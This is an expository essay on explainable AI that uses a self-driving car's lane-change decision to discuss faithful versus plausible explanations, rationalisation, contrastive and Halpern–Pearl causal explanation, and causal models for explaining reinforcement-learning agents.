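# Explaining an AI system's decisions in human terms: what makes an explanation adequate

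## What is claimed when a machine says it held back to avoid a collision

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the part of AI research that tries to tell people why an automated system decided as it did. An early burst of work dealt with expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, so printing the rules at least began to answer the question. Systems that learn from data have no such rules to print. A neural network turns its inputs into a decision through a great many unlabelled numerical weights. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to one another, and took an explanation to be an answer to a why-question. With machines, it is hard to know when to believe such an answer, because a fluent, sensible sentence can still leave out whatever produced the decision.

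Driving is a good test case because each decision involves only a few objects and a wrong decision can kill. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second behind a slow lorry and could move into the left lane to overtake. A van in that lane is 24 metres behind the car and travelling at 28 metres per second. The car stays in its lane and displays the message "I did not change lanes because of a risk of collision."

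### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence sounds like a single statement. Anyone who accepts it accepts five:

1. Changing lanes was an available option.
2. Changing lanes would have risked a collision.
3. The system predicted that risk.
4. The prediction is what made the car stay.
5. What the listener takes from the words is true of the system.

Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true. In a false alarm, the claim that the machine predicted a collision can be true even though the claim about the road is false.

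The option has to have been available to the system, not just to a human driver in the same position. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that generates a set of candidate paths, scores each by how closely it resembles human driving, and follows the one with the highest score. If a car with such a planner came up behind the lorry and none of the candidate paths crossed into the left lane, the car would have had no lane change to reject, however fast the van was going.

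The claim that there was a risk of collision is a claim about the road. It is also a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. The danger is easy to believe if the van was closing at 8 metres per second, but the van may not have existed. Kenny and colleagues studied a real car that kept stopping beside a traffic cone. Shortly before it stopped, the planner's internal category "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, though there was no vehicle ahead. When they removed the cone, the car stopped at the same spot again. The explanation "I stopped for a stopped vehicle" would have accurately described what the planner registered, even though it was false about the road.

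Conversely, the danger can be real when the part of the system that gets the credit did not predict it. In another of the team's tests, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the motion planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and selected paths that would have hit the rider. The car stopped because separate rule-based safety software overruled the planner. It would have been false to say that the planner predicted a collision, even though the car did the right thing for a good reason. Whether "the system predicted it" is true here depends on whether "the system" means the planner or the whole car, and the sentence on the display could mean either.

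Then there is the word "because". Suppose the car has to leave the road at an exit 300 metres ahead, and the planner ranks the lane change below staying put for that reason alone. Another module does forecast a collision with the van, but its forecast feeds the display and has no influence on the ranking. The option was there, the danger was real and the software predicted it, yet the prediction did not make the car stay. The way to find out is an *intervention*: set one factor to a chosen value, leave the rest to respond, and see what changes. Here an engineer could delete the van from the recorded scene and run the decision again. If the car still stays, the van looks idle. (That is not always conclusive, since a second reason can take over when the first disappears, a complication that formal accounts of causation handle.)

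Finally, the listener may misunderstand the explanation. "Risk of collision" names no object, so a passenger who has been watching the lorry may well think the lorry was the danger. Another may suppose that the software weighed the van's speed, but it actually rejects any lane change with a vehicle less than 30 metres behind. That passenger will wrongly expect the car to pull out in front of a slow van at that distance. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation's success depends on what the listener understands as well as on the information it contains. It adds that people fill gaps in an account of a machine by imagining how they would have acted in its place, which an "I" on the display encourages them to do.

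### A model of the road and a model of the decision

Claims about the road and claims about the system need different evidence, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one to support the other.

A *world model* is a system's model of how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Software uses one when it predicts where the van will be two seconds after the car pulls out. A *policy* is the rule or network that turns the system's observations into actions. A policy may work with or without a world model. For example, a network that learned by copying human drivers could stay behind lorries whenever a van approaches without ever computing what would happen if it pulled out.

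An outsider can use a *structural causal model* to describe either the road or the decision. Such a model is a set of variables, each with an equation for how it depends on its direct causes. For the road, the natural variables are objects and their properties, such as the van's position and speed, so the result is called an *object-level model*, as opposed to one over pixels. For the decision, the variables would include the speed the software assigned to the van, any forecast it made, the scores of the candidate paths and the path it followed. Someone with perfect equations for the road would learn only that pulling out was dangerous. To find out whether the danger affected the choice, they would need the equations for the decision.

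Statisticians face the same choice. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of crediting each input with a share of a model's output. In one example, a model predicts death within five years without receiving body mass index as an input. A method that follows correlations in the data still gives body mass index some of the credit, because it varies with inputs the model does use. A method that intervenes on the inputs gives it none. Chen and colleagues think each method has its place. A biologist may care about the correlations, while an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model. The passenger asking about the lane change is in the applicant's position. The van may be a good reason to stay in the lane, and may correlate with whatever the software responded to, even if the software did not respond to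 the van itself.

The passenger wants to know the *causal basis* of the decision, meaning the inputs and internal states that made the difference to what the system decided. This is narrower than the causes of everything that happened. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera led the software to read a 20 km/h sign as 50, the car drove at 50, and a bump it could not observe threw it off course. The misread limit belongs to the causal basis of driving at 50, and the debris explains the misreading. The bump helped cause the crash but had no part in the decision.

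A causal basis also depends on the question. Someone who asks why usually has an alternative in mind, the *contrast*, which Miller calls the foil. If the question is "Why stay in lane rather than change?", the answer is the van. If it is "Why do 20 metres per second rather than 28?", the answer is the lorry. This matters for systems that produce reasons as they drive. A *driving vision-language-action model* is a network that takes camera images and produces both text about the scene and a planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one whose training examples pair a driving decision from a fixed list with only those factors that directly influenced it. Two decisions on that list apply to the car behind the lorry, keeping its lane and following a slower vehicle. A reason for following the lorry can be correct without explaining why the car did not overtake.

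### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations that most later work relies on. The paper is about language-processing systems, but the distinction applies to other systems too. A *faithful explanation* correctly reports what caused the decision. A *plausible explanation* convinces a listener, whether or not it is faithful. In the case of the coming exit, "because of a risk of collision" is plausible but unfaithful. "Approaching stopped vehicle", given beside a traffic cone on an empty stretch of tarmac, is faithful to the planner but hard for anyone in the car to believe.

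On their account, an explanation that misreports a model's reasoning is more dangerous when it is convincing than when it looks wrong. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be how the model reasoned.

Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility. Checking whether users perform better with the explanations does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make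 better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

An explanation still needs testing when it is built into the planner. Kenny and colleagues designed their planner so that the scores of the candidate paths depend only on categories such as "Close to cyclist", and so they call the resulting explanations causally faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat "interpretable by design" as a claim to test like any other. Removing the cone was such a test, and it is better evidence of faithfulness than the diagram of the network. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that the category still does not explain why the planner placed an empty road in it.

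Every explanation leaves something out, so none short enough to read would be faithful if faithfulness meant a complete and exact account. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees and that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the idea of degrees, and requires that any check be able to refute the explanation.

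Researchers differ on how much an explanation's plausibility should count. Miller allows that when the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing account might sometimes matter more than the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, treats persuasion as something the explainer wants, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue. Jacovi and colleagues later argued that an explanation succeeds if the system's further behaviour does not contradict the listener's picture of it. In their view, faithfulness helps with this but is not strictly necessary. They point out that people accept explanations from one another without any guarantee of correctness.

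There is something to that, but a good deal then depends on how hard anyone looks. A passenger who only ever approaches the exit in heavy traffic will find nothing to contradict the collision story. The first empty left lane would expose it. A more demanding measure is *simulatability*, which means how well someone who has read an explanation can predict what the system does in other cases. (The word has an older sense. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used it for models simple enough that a person could work through the whole calculation.)

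### Post hoc explanation and rationalisation

A *post hoc explanation* is one produced after the decision. If the car's computer stores the scores of its candidate paths and a program later turns them into a sentence, the sentence is post hoc but may be entirely faithful. "Post hoc" therefore shouldn't be a term of abuse, though people often use it as one. Lipton, who contrasts post hoc explanation with transparency about how a model works, notes that people's verbal explanations of their own decisions are also post hoc.

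*Rationalisation* is the fault of giving a reason that fits a decision without regard to what caused it. Suppose a language model receives the video and the fact that the car stayed, and must supply a good reason. It will write "risk of collision" whether the van or the exit caused the decision, and will sometimes be right by luck. Jacovi and Goldberg give a similar case, a text generator that learns from explanations people have written, as their first example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness.

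Producing an explanation before an action does not guarantee that the explanation influences the action. *Alpamayo-R1* generates its reasoning text first and then uses it as one of the inputs to its path, so the text is not post hoc, but it could still have little effect on the path.

A rationalisation also differs from a *justification*, which Miller defines as an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how the system reached it. "Staying was right, because a van was coming up fast" is a justification, and it is true even if the software never detected the van. It becomes a problem when someone presents it as the cause of the decision.

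### Who asks, and why

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, attribute the demand for explanations of driving to a desire for transparency, accountability and trust, and to the need to show compliance with regulation. These demands come from different groups. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes road users, developers, regulators together with insurers, and the management of car companies. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) distinguishes the public, technical staff and regulators, and adds that the need for explanations varies with the driving task and how much of it the car does alone.

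The person behind the wheel needs a reason most urgently. Zewe (2026), in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, a news article on the Kenny team's September paper in *Nature*, gives the example of a car that brakes for no apparent reason and blocks an emergency vehicle. Someone has to react within seconds, and may do the wrong thing if they mistake the cause. In one of the team's road tests, the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up zone. The safety driver blamed the zone, but the readout indicated parked vehicles close by, and the car set off again once the driver had moved it away from them. An engineer would want more detail, enough to find and repair the fault.

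Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, turned such needs into a draft standard for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The draft calls for information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and in a form the recipient can use. It sets levels of transparency for each of five groups of recipients: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users of robots, one level calls for a "why did you just do that?" function, and the next for a function that answers "what would you do if…?" For accident investigators, a high level requires the machine to log its high-level decisions and the reasons for them. Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022) published the finished standard as the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*.

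The same eleven words on the display serve people with different stakes. A passenger mostly wants to know what the car will do next time, so the impression of the car that the words leave matters most. After a crash, an investigator will want to know whether the danger was real, whether the software predicted it and whether the prediction had any effect, and would prefer the log to the displayed sentence. The manufacturer may mainly want the passenger to feel safe. Lipton asked how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing", and a company that writes explanations for its own cars has an interest in making them appeasing.

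## Causes, contrasts and reasons

When the car stayed in its lane only because the exit was coming up, the van was a good reason to stay, but it wasn't why the car stayed. The philosopher Donald Davidson observed the same distinction in human action. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he wrote that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason.

### Having a reason and acting on it

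Suppose a committee member votes against a colleague's plan. She thinks the plan is too expensive, and she also dislikes the colleague. Either reason would make sense of the vote, but she may have acted on only one. Davidson held that when we say she voted against the plan because of its cost, "because" reports a cause. His argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, is that we have many reasons for acting as we do, and only a causal reading can single out the one we acted on.

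This answer was unpopular. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes of anything. On their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Giving a reason meant justifying the action by showing what the agent saw in it or how it fitted a familiar pattern, much as one explains a chess move by the threat it parries. This view is partly right, because a sneeze has causes but no reasons, so a list of causes can miss what is special about a reason. But the committee member's dislike and her worry about money both fit the pattern, so the pattern can't show which of them moved her.

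*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* offers the non-causal side a reply to Davidson. His supporters have to say that one reason was stronger than the other, and their opponents can then say the same without mentioning causes. The debate about people continues, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as dominant. The reply helps little in the case of a planner that scores its options, because the strength of a reason there is a number in the score, and the stronger consideration is the one whose number changed the ranking.

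The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes *normative* reasons, which favour an action, from *motivating* reasons, which guide the agent. Philosophers on both sides can accept this distinction. In one of the entry's examples, a man called Galahad is busy with something wholly pointless because of false beliefs and crazy desires. His reasons explain what he does, but nothing justifies it. Much the same is true of the planner that stopped beside a traffic cone for a vehicle that did not exist.

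However, a desire and a belief can cause a movement without being the person's reason for it. Davidson's 1963 paper gave only necessary conditions for acting for a reason, and in "Freedom to Act" (1973) he showed that they are not sufficient. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement, and they would have made sense of it had he let go on purpose, but he did not let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson despaired of saying in general terms which causal chains amount to acting for a reason.

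Software can have deviant chains too. Suppose that forecasting the van's path takes so long that the planner misses its deadline, and a fallback routine keeps the car in its lane. The forecast predicts a collision, which is a good reason to stay, and the forecast causes the car to stay. But the car would also have stayed if an equally slow forecast had predicted no collision. The problem is easier to handle here than in the climber's case, because an engineer can keep the delay and change only what the forecast predicts.

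### Which information about causes

If reasons explain by being causes, we can start by asking which facts about causes make an explanation. The philosopher David Lewis gave the broadest answer in 1986: "To explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history" (quoted in Halpern and Pearl, 2008, *Causes and Explanations*). If the van's driver overslept and is hurrying to work, for example, the alarm clock is part of the causal history of the car's staying behind the lorry. Lewis identified what kind of information an explanation gives, but not which piece of it a particular person needs.

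James Woodward's 2003 account adds a test. Within a chosen set of variables, one is a direct cause of another if some intervention on the first changes the second while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. An explanation has to do more than identify a factor that passes this test. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) quotes Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock's view that an explanation should equip people to answer a variety of "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, would the car have pulled out if the van had been 60 metres back, or if it had been a motorcycle?

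The missed deadline shows why one such question is not enough. Without the van, the software has no path to forecast, so it meets its deadline and overtakes. Anyone who ran only that experiment would conclude that the danger had kept the car in its lane. But the car also stays in its lane if the fast van is replaced with a slow, harmless one that takes just as long to forecast. The explanation "because the planner ran out of time" correctly predicts this, while "because of a risk of collision" does not.

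The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability) narrowed the candidate causes in another way, by using the contrast in the question. He argued in 1990 that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we need a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of what did not. Suppose the passenger asks why the car is staying behind this lorry when it overtook the last one. Both lorries were slow and the road was wet both times, so neither fact explains the difference, although both may have influenced the planner's scores. A van was present only the second time, so it can explain the difference.

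Lipton's condition can make explaining easier. Only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a late complication, so the infection is a poor reason to expect paresis in any one patient. Yet if Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, the infection explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis. Similarly, a car's designers may be able to explain why it stayed in its lane this time but changed lanes last time, even if they can't explain why its network gave the lane change that exact score.

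### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned such ideas into a definition precise enough for a program to check. They represent how things work as a structural causal model, and the listener as the set of situations the listener considers possible.

In a deliberately simple model of the decision, the software keeps the car in its lane if a van is close behind in the left lane, or if a solid line, which is illegal to cross, separates the lanes. Otherwise it overtakes. A passenger who knows this rule asks why the car is still behind the lorry. She can't see the mirrors or the road markings, so she can't tell which of three situations holds: a van and no solid line, a solid line and no van, or both.

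On Halpern and Pearl's definition, "There was a van close behind" explains the car's staying, for this passenger, if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome is certain. The car stayed in every situation she considers possible.
2. In each of those situations that contains a van, the van caused the car to stay.
3. The statement has no idle parts. "There was a van and it was raining" fails, because the van alone meets condition 2.
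4. She did not already know it and has not ruled it out. At least one of her situations contains a van, and at least one does not.

The statement meets Halpern and Pearl's conditions, and so does "The line was solid", even if the line was broken. They point out that the conditions refer only to what the listener considers possible, and that anyone who wants an explanation to be actually true can add that requirement. The requirement can hardly be optional when a machine explains itself, because without it a rationalisation would count as an explanation whenever it cited something that would have caused the choice if it had been present.

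What counts as an explanation depends on what the passenger already knows. If she has seen the van in the mirror, telling her about it fails condition 4. She may still be puzzled, because she may not know how the software treats vans. Halpern and Pearl's general definition therefore allows an explanation to include part of the causal model, here the rule that a van close behind rules out a lane change. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. He worked with asbestos, and asbestos raises the risk of lung cancer. Someone who knows only one of these facts needs to hear the other. If a van were the only thing that could ever keep the car in its lane, a passenger who knew that could infer the van's presence when the car stayed in its lane, so there would be nothing left to explain to her.

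An explanation can also be good without being complete. Suppose the software stays in lane only for vans that are closing fast. "There was a van" then fails condition 2, since the passenger can imagine a situation with a slow van and a solid line, where the van did not keep the car in its lane. Halpern and Pearl call such a statement a *partial explanation*. They measure its goodness by the probability that it explains the outcome, given that it is true. If the passenger thinks that nine in ten vans in such situations are closing fast, the goodness is 0.9. A statement can score highly on this measure and still be nearly worthless. Oxygen helps to cause a forest fire, but learning that oxygen was present would hardly lead anyone to expect one. So they add a second measure, *explanatory power*, and admit they have no way to settle the trade-off between power and probability.

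*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) sets out a newer version of the definition, which Halpern revised in 2016. The statement must now be sufficient, meaning that if we intervened to place a van behind the car, the car would stay in its lane in every situation the passenger considers possible. With sufficiency alone, irrelevant facts would qualify. If the car stays in its lane in all those situations, it also does so when we make it rain, so rain would count as an explanation. The definition therefore keeps a weaker causal condition: in every situation where there was a van and the car stayed in its lane, at least some part of the statement must belong to a cause of the car's staying. The statement still can't contain unnecessary parts, and the passenger must think it possible that there was a van and the car stayed in its lane.

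Under the revised definition, the listener no longer has to be certain that the car stayed in its lane. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, illustrate the difference with a fire that either lightning or a match could start. If the listener thinks there may have been no fire, the original definition yields no explanation, while the revised one accepts both the lightning and the match. The revised definition also no longer requires an explanation to tell the listener something new, and only uses novelty to classify an explanation as non-trivial. McAreavey and Liu then repair a contrastive definition that Miller had built on the original. This definition pairs the actual fact with the one that would have led to the alternative. For example, the car stayed in its lane rather than changing lanes because there was a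 van rather than no van.

McAreavey and Liu report that Borner also objected to the revision, saying it is inconsistent about what a speaker may leave out. Sometimes it omits what the listener already believes, and sometimes what the listener could work out. Harding and colleagues keep only the first of the original conditions. On their account, "because" must cite a real cause, and an explanation is good to the extent that it helps the listener make better decisions. In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour asks why. He is wondering whether to replace his own thatch, so he needs to hear about the roof. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024), by contrast, works with a single situation and so leaves out the listener's knowledge.

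That may be reasonable for software that labels pictures. It would be a drawback in the car example, where one person asking has seen the van and another has not. But what a listener doesn't know can affect only which causes are worth mentioning, not whether the van was a cause.

### A van and a solid line

Now suppose that there really is a van close behind and a solid line as well. Either would have kept the car in its lane. An engineer who can edit the recorded scene gets these results:

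| Van | Line | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| present | solid | stay |
| absent | solid | stay |
| present | broken | stay |
| absent | broken | change lanes |

Lawyers use a "but for" test for causes, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Either the van or the line alone would have kept the car in its lane, so removing just one would have changed nothing. By this test, neither is a cause, and the car had no reason to stay in its lane.

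Halpern and Pearl's way out is to apply the test under altered circumstances. Imagine the line broken, and the van makes all the difference. Imagine the van gone, and the line does. Their earlier definitions therefore count each as a cause, with extra conditions to keep this freedom from making a cause of everything. (Woodward's test for direct causes also lets through both, since it too allows the other variables to take values they did not actually have.)

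Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule so that we may hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. When we test whether the van alone caused the decision, we therefore can't suppose that the solid line was broken. The decision changes only if we remove both the van and the line, so the cause is the pair, and each is part of it. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. The revised definition of explanation requires only part of a cause, so "There was a van close behind" still explains the decision to the passenger with the book.

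The explanation might still mislead her. If she hears only about the van, she will expect the car to overtake once the van has passed, but the car won't.

Suppose the software instead checks the road markings first and discards any path across a solid line before the collision check begins. The four results in the table stay the same, even though the van now plays no part in the decision. Halpern's paper discusses a case with this structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then removes Suzy's throw. The bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. For the car, we hold fixed the fact that the collision check rejected nothing, then remove the solid line. The car changes lanes, so the line was a cause, but no similar test shows that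 the van was one.

This limits any test that removes one object and observes what the system does. If the van is removed and the car still stays where it is, the test shows that the van was not needed, given everything else in the scene, but the van may still have been part of the cause. Removing objects in combination would reveal that, but ten candidate factors make 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all. Even a complete set of results would not distinguish software that checked both the van and the line from software that never checked the van. To tell them apart, an engineer has to look at the intermediate steps, such as whether the collision check ran and what it returned.

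Whoever builds the model partly chooses which steps to include, and that choice affects what counts as a cause. Halpern shows that if the forest-fire model includes variables for how the fire came about (by lightning alone, by the match alone or by both), then lightning counts as a cause in its own right even when a match fell too. Halpern regards this as a merit, because someone who includes the mechanism presumably cares about it. Two honest engineers could therefore agree on everything the car did and still disagree about whether the van was a cause or part of one.

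### What the choice depended on and what it was for

The counterfactuals so far have been of the kind "if the van had been absent, the car would have changed lanes." People who explain why they held back usually mention another kind, "if the car had changed lanes, the van would have hit it." The van would have reached the car in three seconds if neither had changed speed.

"Had the van been absent, the car would have changed lanes" identifies what the car's choice depended on, and the equations for the decision determine whether it is true. "Had the car changed lanes, the van would have hit it" gives the reason for the choice. Whether that is true depends on the equations for the road, including how hard the van's driver would have braked.

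Whether the van caused the car to stay in its lane and whether it would have hit the car are separate questions. If the car follows the crude rule that rejects any lane change with a vehicle less than 30 metres behind, and the van is travelling at only 18 metres per second, the car stays because of the van, even though the van is dropping back and would not have hit it. In the case of the coming exit, the van would have hit the car if it had changed lanes, but the car would have stayed even without the van.

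An explanation that leaves out the danger of a crash can be entirely faithful and still baffling. "I stayed because there was a van" would be just as true of a car whose network had learned to avoid vans for no good reason, and the passenger would not know whether to expect the same response to a bus. An explanation that mentions only the crash justifies the decision but gives no evidence that the danger influenced it. This is a more manageable form of the old dispute about reasons. Davidson's opponents were right that a reason shows the point of an action, but Davidson was right that a reason can do this without being the one the agent acted on.

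A further counterfactual connects the two: if the software had forecast no collision, it would have changed lanes even with the van there. If that is true, and the forecast affected the decision through what it predicted rather than by causing a missed deadline, then the car stayed because it predicted a crash. An engineer can test this by overwriting the forecast while leaving the van in place. The test requires a forecast, however, and a network that learned by copying human drivers may stay behind the lorry without making one. In that case, the danger may explain why the human drivers held back, and so why the network learned to, but the car made no prediction that could have been its reason.

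Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers in explainable AI have not reached agreement because they have neglected the causal model of the system being explained, which would give explanations a standard of correctness. Karimi uses a model of the world for questions about bias in the environment and a model of the network for questions about its internal workings. Karimi also argues that the true causal model would be enough to answer the main questions people ask about AI systems. It would answer every what-if question about the van, but it would not determine which of those answers the car should display.

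### How people explain things to each other

People make that selection all the time, and Miller thought AI researchers should find out how. He complained that most of them relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications, concentrating on everyday explanations of particular events, and drew four main findings.

People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they do not state the alternative. They rarely expect the whole cause, and pick out one or two causes from a list that may be endless, with biases that psychologists have studied. They find statistics less satisfying than causes, so that "cars stay in lane in 80 per cent of such cases" leaves the passenger's question where it was unless someone also explains the pattern. And explanation is social. It passes knowledge from one person to another, usually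 in conversation, and the speaker shapes it around what they think the listener believes. Halpern and Pearl's set of possible situations is a spare, formal version of the same thought. (Experiments on which kinds of explanation people prefer are a separate matter.)

The obvious objection is that habits are not a standard of truth. People also accept flattering or simple explanations, and Miller describes their selection of causes as biased. For example, they tend to cite whatever was unusual. An ordinary driver who sees both the van and the solid line will probably mention the van, because solid lines are familiar. That answer is false for software that checked the markings first.

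The objection is sound, but it doesn't count equally against all four findings. Contrast is part of what the passenger asked, so an answer to a different contrast doesn't answer her question. Selection and conversation govern which truths to tell, and they do no harm as long as the speaker chooses among real causes, as in Harding and colleagues' account. Michael Strevens, whom they quote as an opponent, would keep even this choice out of the theory of explanation. He compares the conventions of communication to the atmospheric distortion that an astronomer studies to see the stars more clearly.

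The finding about statistics needs the most care when applied to self-driving cars, because a probability can be part of the reason for a car's decision. A planner may reject a lane change because it forecasts a 2 per cent chance of colliding with a van and its limit is 1 per cent. Most passengers would rather hear about the van than the probability. But "the van would have hit us" presents a small risk as a near certainty, and a passenger who believes it will misjudge how cautious the car is.

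## Causal models built from objects

The passenger wants to know whether the car stayed in its lane because of the danger from the van. If the car's planner uses a model of objects, a little arithmetic is enough to answer her question.

### The arithmetic of a lane change

The van is 24 metres behind the car and closing at 8 metres per second. If a lane change takes 4 seconds and the car can't speed up until the change is complete, the van gains 8 × 4 = 32 metres in that time. Unless the van brakes, the car needs a gap of more than 32 metres, and it has only 24.

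Most drivers would brake. Let the model give the van a probability of 0.1 of failing to. The designers also have to decide how bad a collision is compared with the time lost behind a lorry. Say they set a collision at minus 1,000 points and overtaking at plus 5, and to keep the sum simple the car gets the 5 points in any event. The planner multiplies the points for each outcome by its probability and adds them up:

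- Changing lanes: 0.1 × (−1,000) + 5 = −95
- Staying: 0
- Changing lanes with no van there: +5

The planner takes the option with the higher score, so the car stays in its lane. If p is the estimated probability of a collision, changing lanes scores 5 − 1,000p. The car will change lanes only if that score is above zero, which requires p to be below 0.005, or 1 in 200.

An engineer can now change one thing at a time and rerun the sum.

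| Intervention | Probability of collision | Score for changing lanes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | −95 | stay |
| Remove the van | 0 | +5 | change lanes |
| Move the van back to 60 metres | 0 | +5 | change lanes |
| Slow the van to 18 metres per second | 0 | +5 | change lanes |
| Keep the van, overwrite the forecast with "no collision" | 0 | +5 | change lanes |
| Make the van fail to brake only 1 time in 100 | 0.01 | −5 | stay |
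| Cut the cost of a collision to 40 points | 0.1 | +1 | change lanes |

Removing the van changes the decision, and so does overwriting the forecast while the van is still there. So the car stayed in its lane because the planner predicted a possible collision with the van, and "I did not change lanes because of a risk of collision" is a faithful explanation. A more useful explanation might be "A van would have caught up with us before I finished changing lanes, and it might not have braked." From this, a listener can work out that the car would pull out in front of a van that was 60 metres back or dropping behind.

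The car stayed partly because its designers penalized collisions so heavily. This cause is in the last row, and neither sentence mentions it. A passenger can take it for granted, but an engineer who wants to understand why the car is so cautious needs to know about it.

Objects are useful variables because they are easy to remove or change. In an object-level model, the van is one entry in a list, and its speed is one number. Deleting the van from a camera image would mean repainting every pixel it covers and guessing what was behind it.

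All this depends on the planner having used these numbers to choose. If a neural network made the choice and an engineer calculated the numbers afterwards, the same table would show only what a careful planner would have done. Researchers have built several kinds of causal models for explanation, which differ in how closely they are tied to the process that made the choice.

### Chains from actions to rewards

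Much of this work concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In 2020 Prashan Madumal, Tim Miller (who wrote the survey of human explanation) and colleagues proposed *action influence models* to explain such agents' behaviour. An ordinary structural causal model has one equation for each variable. An action influence model has a separate equation for each variable under each action, because which factors affect a variable can depend on what the agent does. For example, whether the car collides depends on the gap to the van if it changes lanes, but on the gap to the lorry if it stays.

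The explanation is a causal chain from the action to the reward. Changing lanes puts the car in the van's path, the gap closes, the two may collide, and a collision reduces the reward by 1,000 points. To answer "Why stay rather than change?", the program compares this chain with the one for staying.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) lists the method's drawbacks. Experts have to supply the graph of what affects what, the agent must have a finite list of actions, and the equations are too inaccurate for training an agent. The program learns the equations by regression, but the agent it explains learns to play without a world model, so the agent never uses the graph. If the experts draw an arrow from the van to the collision, the explanation can cite the van even if the agent was responding to something else.

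Yu and colleagues replaced the experts with a statistical test. Their program records how the variables in a game change from one step to the next. It draws an arrow from one variable to the next value of another only if the first still helps predict that value after accounting for the action and every other variable. A neural network then learns an equation that predicts each variable from its direct causes. The network also produces attention weights, which measure how much each cause matters under a given action. Dropping the small weights leaves a separate graph for each action. To explain a move, the program simulates several steps ahead and traces every path from the present state to a reward.

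They tried this on a task from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which the agent earns a point for each marine it produces within 15 minutes. The game's interface supplies hundreds of variables, which they cut by hand to six: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the money and the time. In one example the agent builds supply depots, which earn no points directly. The chain shows that barracks require a depot, that marines come from barracks, and that the number of depots limits the number of marines.

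The agent had also learned to play inside simulations run by this same causal model. Yu and colleagues argue that using one model for training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This certainly ties the explanations more closely to the agent than causal arrows drawn by experts do. But the trained policy is a network that picks its next building without running the model. The causal chain shows why building depots helped the agent during training, and so why the network learned to build them, but not that anything in the network predicted the marines on this occasion.

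The program found no arrow from workers to money, though any human player knows that more workers bring in more minerals. Yu and colleagues attribute this mistake to the agent having tried too few workers for the effect to show. The graph is wrong about StarCraft, but it may still be an accurate guide to this agent, because building workers earned no extra money in the simulations the agent practised on.

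A second experiment, on landing a simulated spacecraft, is less convincing. They trained the agent, then fitted the causal model to 150,000 recorded steps. The program found nothing that influenced whether the craft came to rest, and they concluded that coming to rest was not an important consideration in the agent's policy. That doesn't follow, because the policy was finished before the model existed, and the gap in the graph shows only that the recorded flights didn't reveal what brings the craft to rest.

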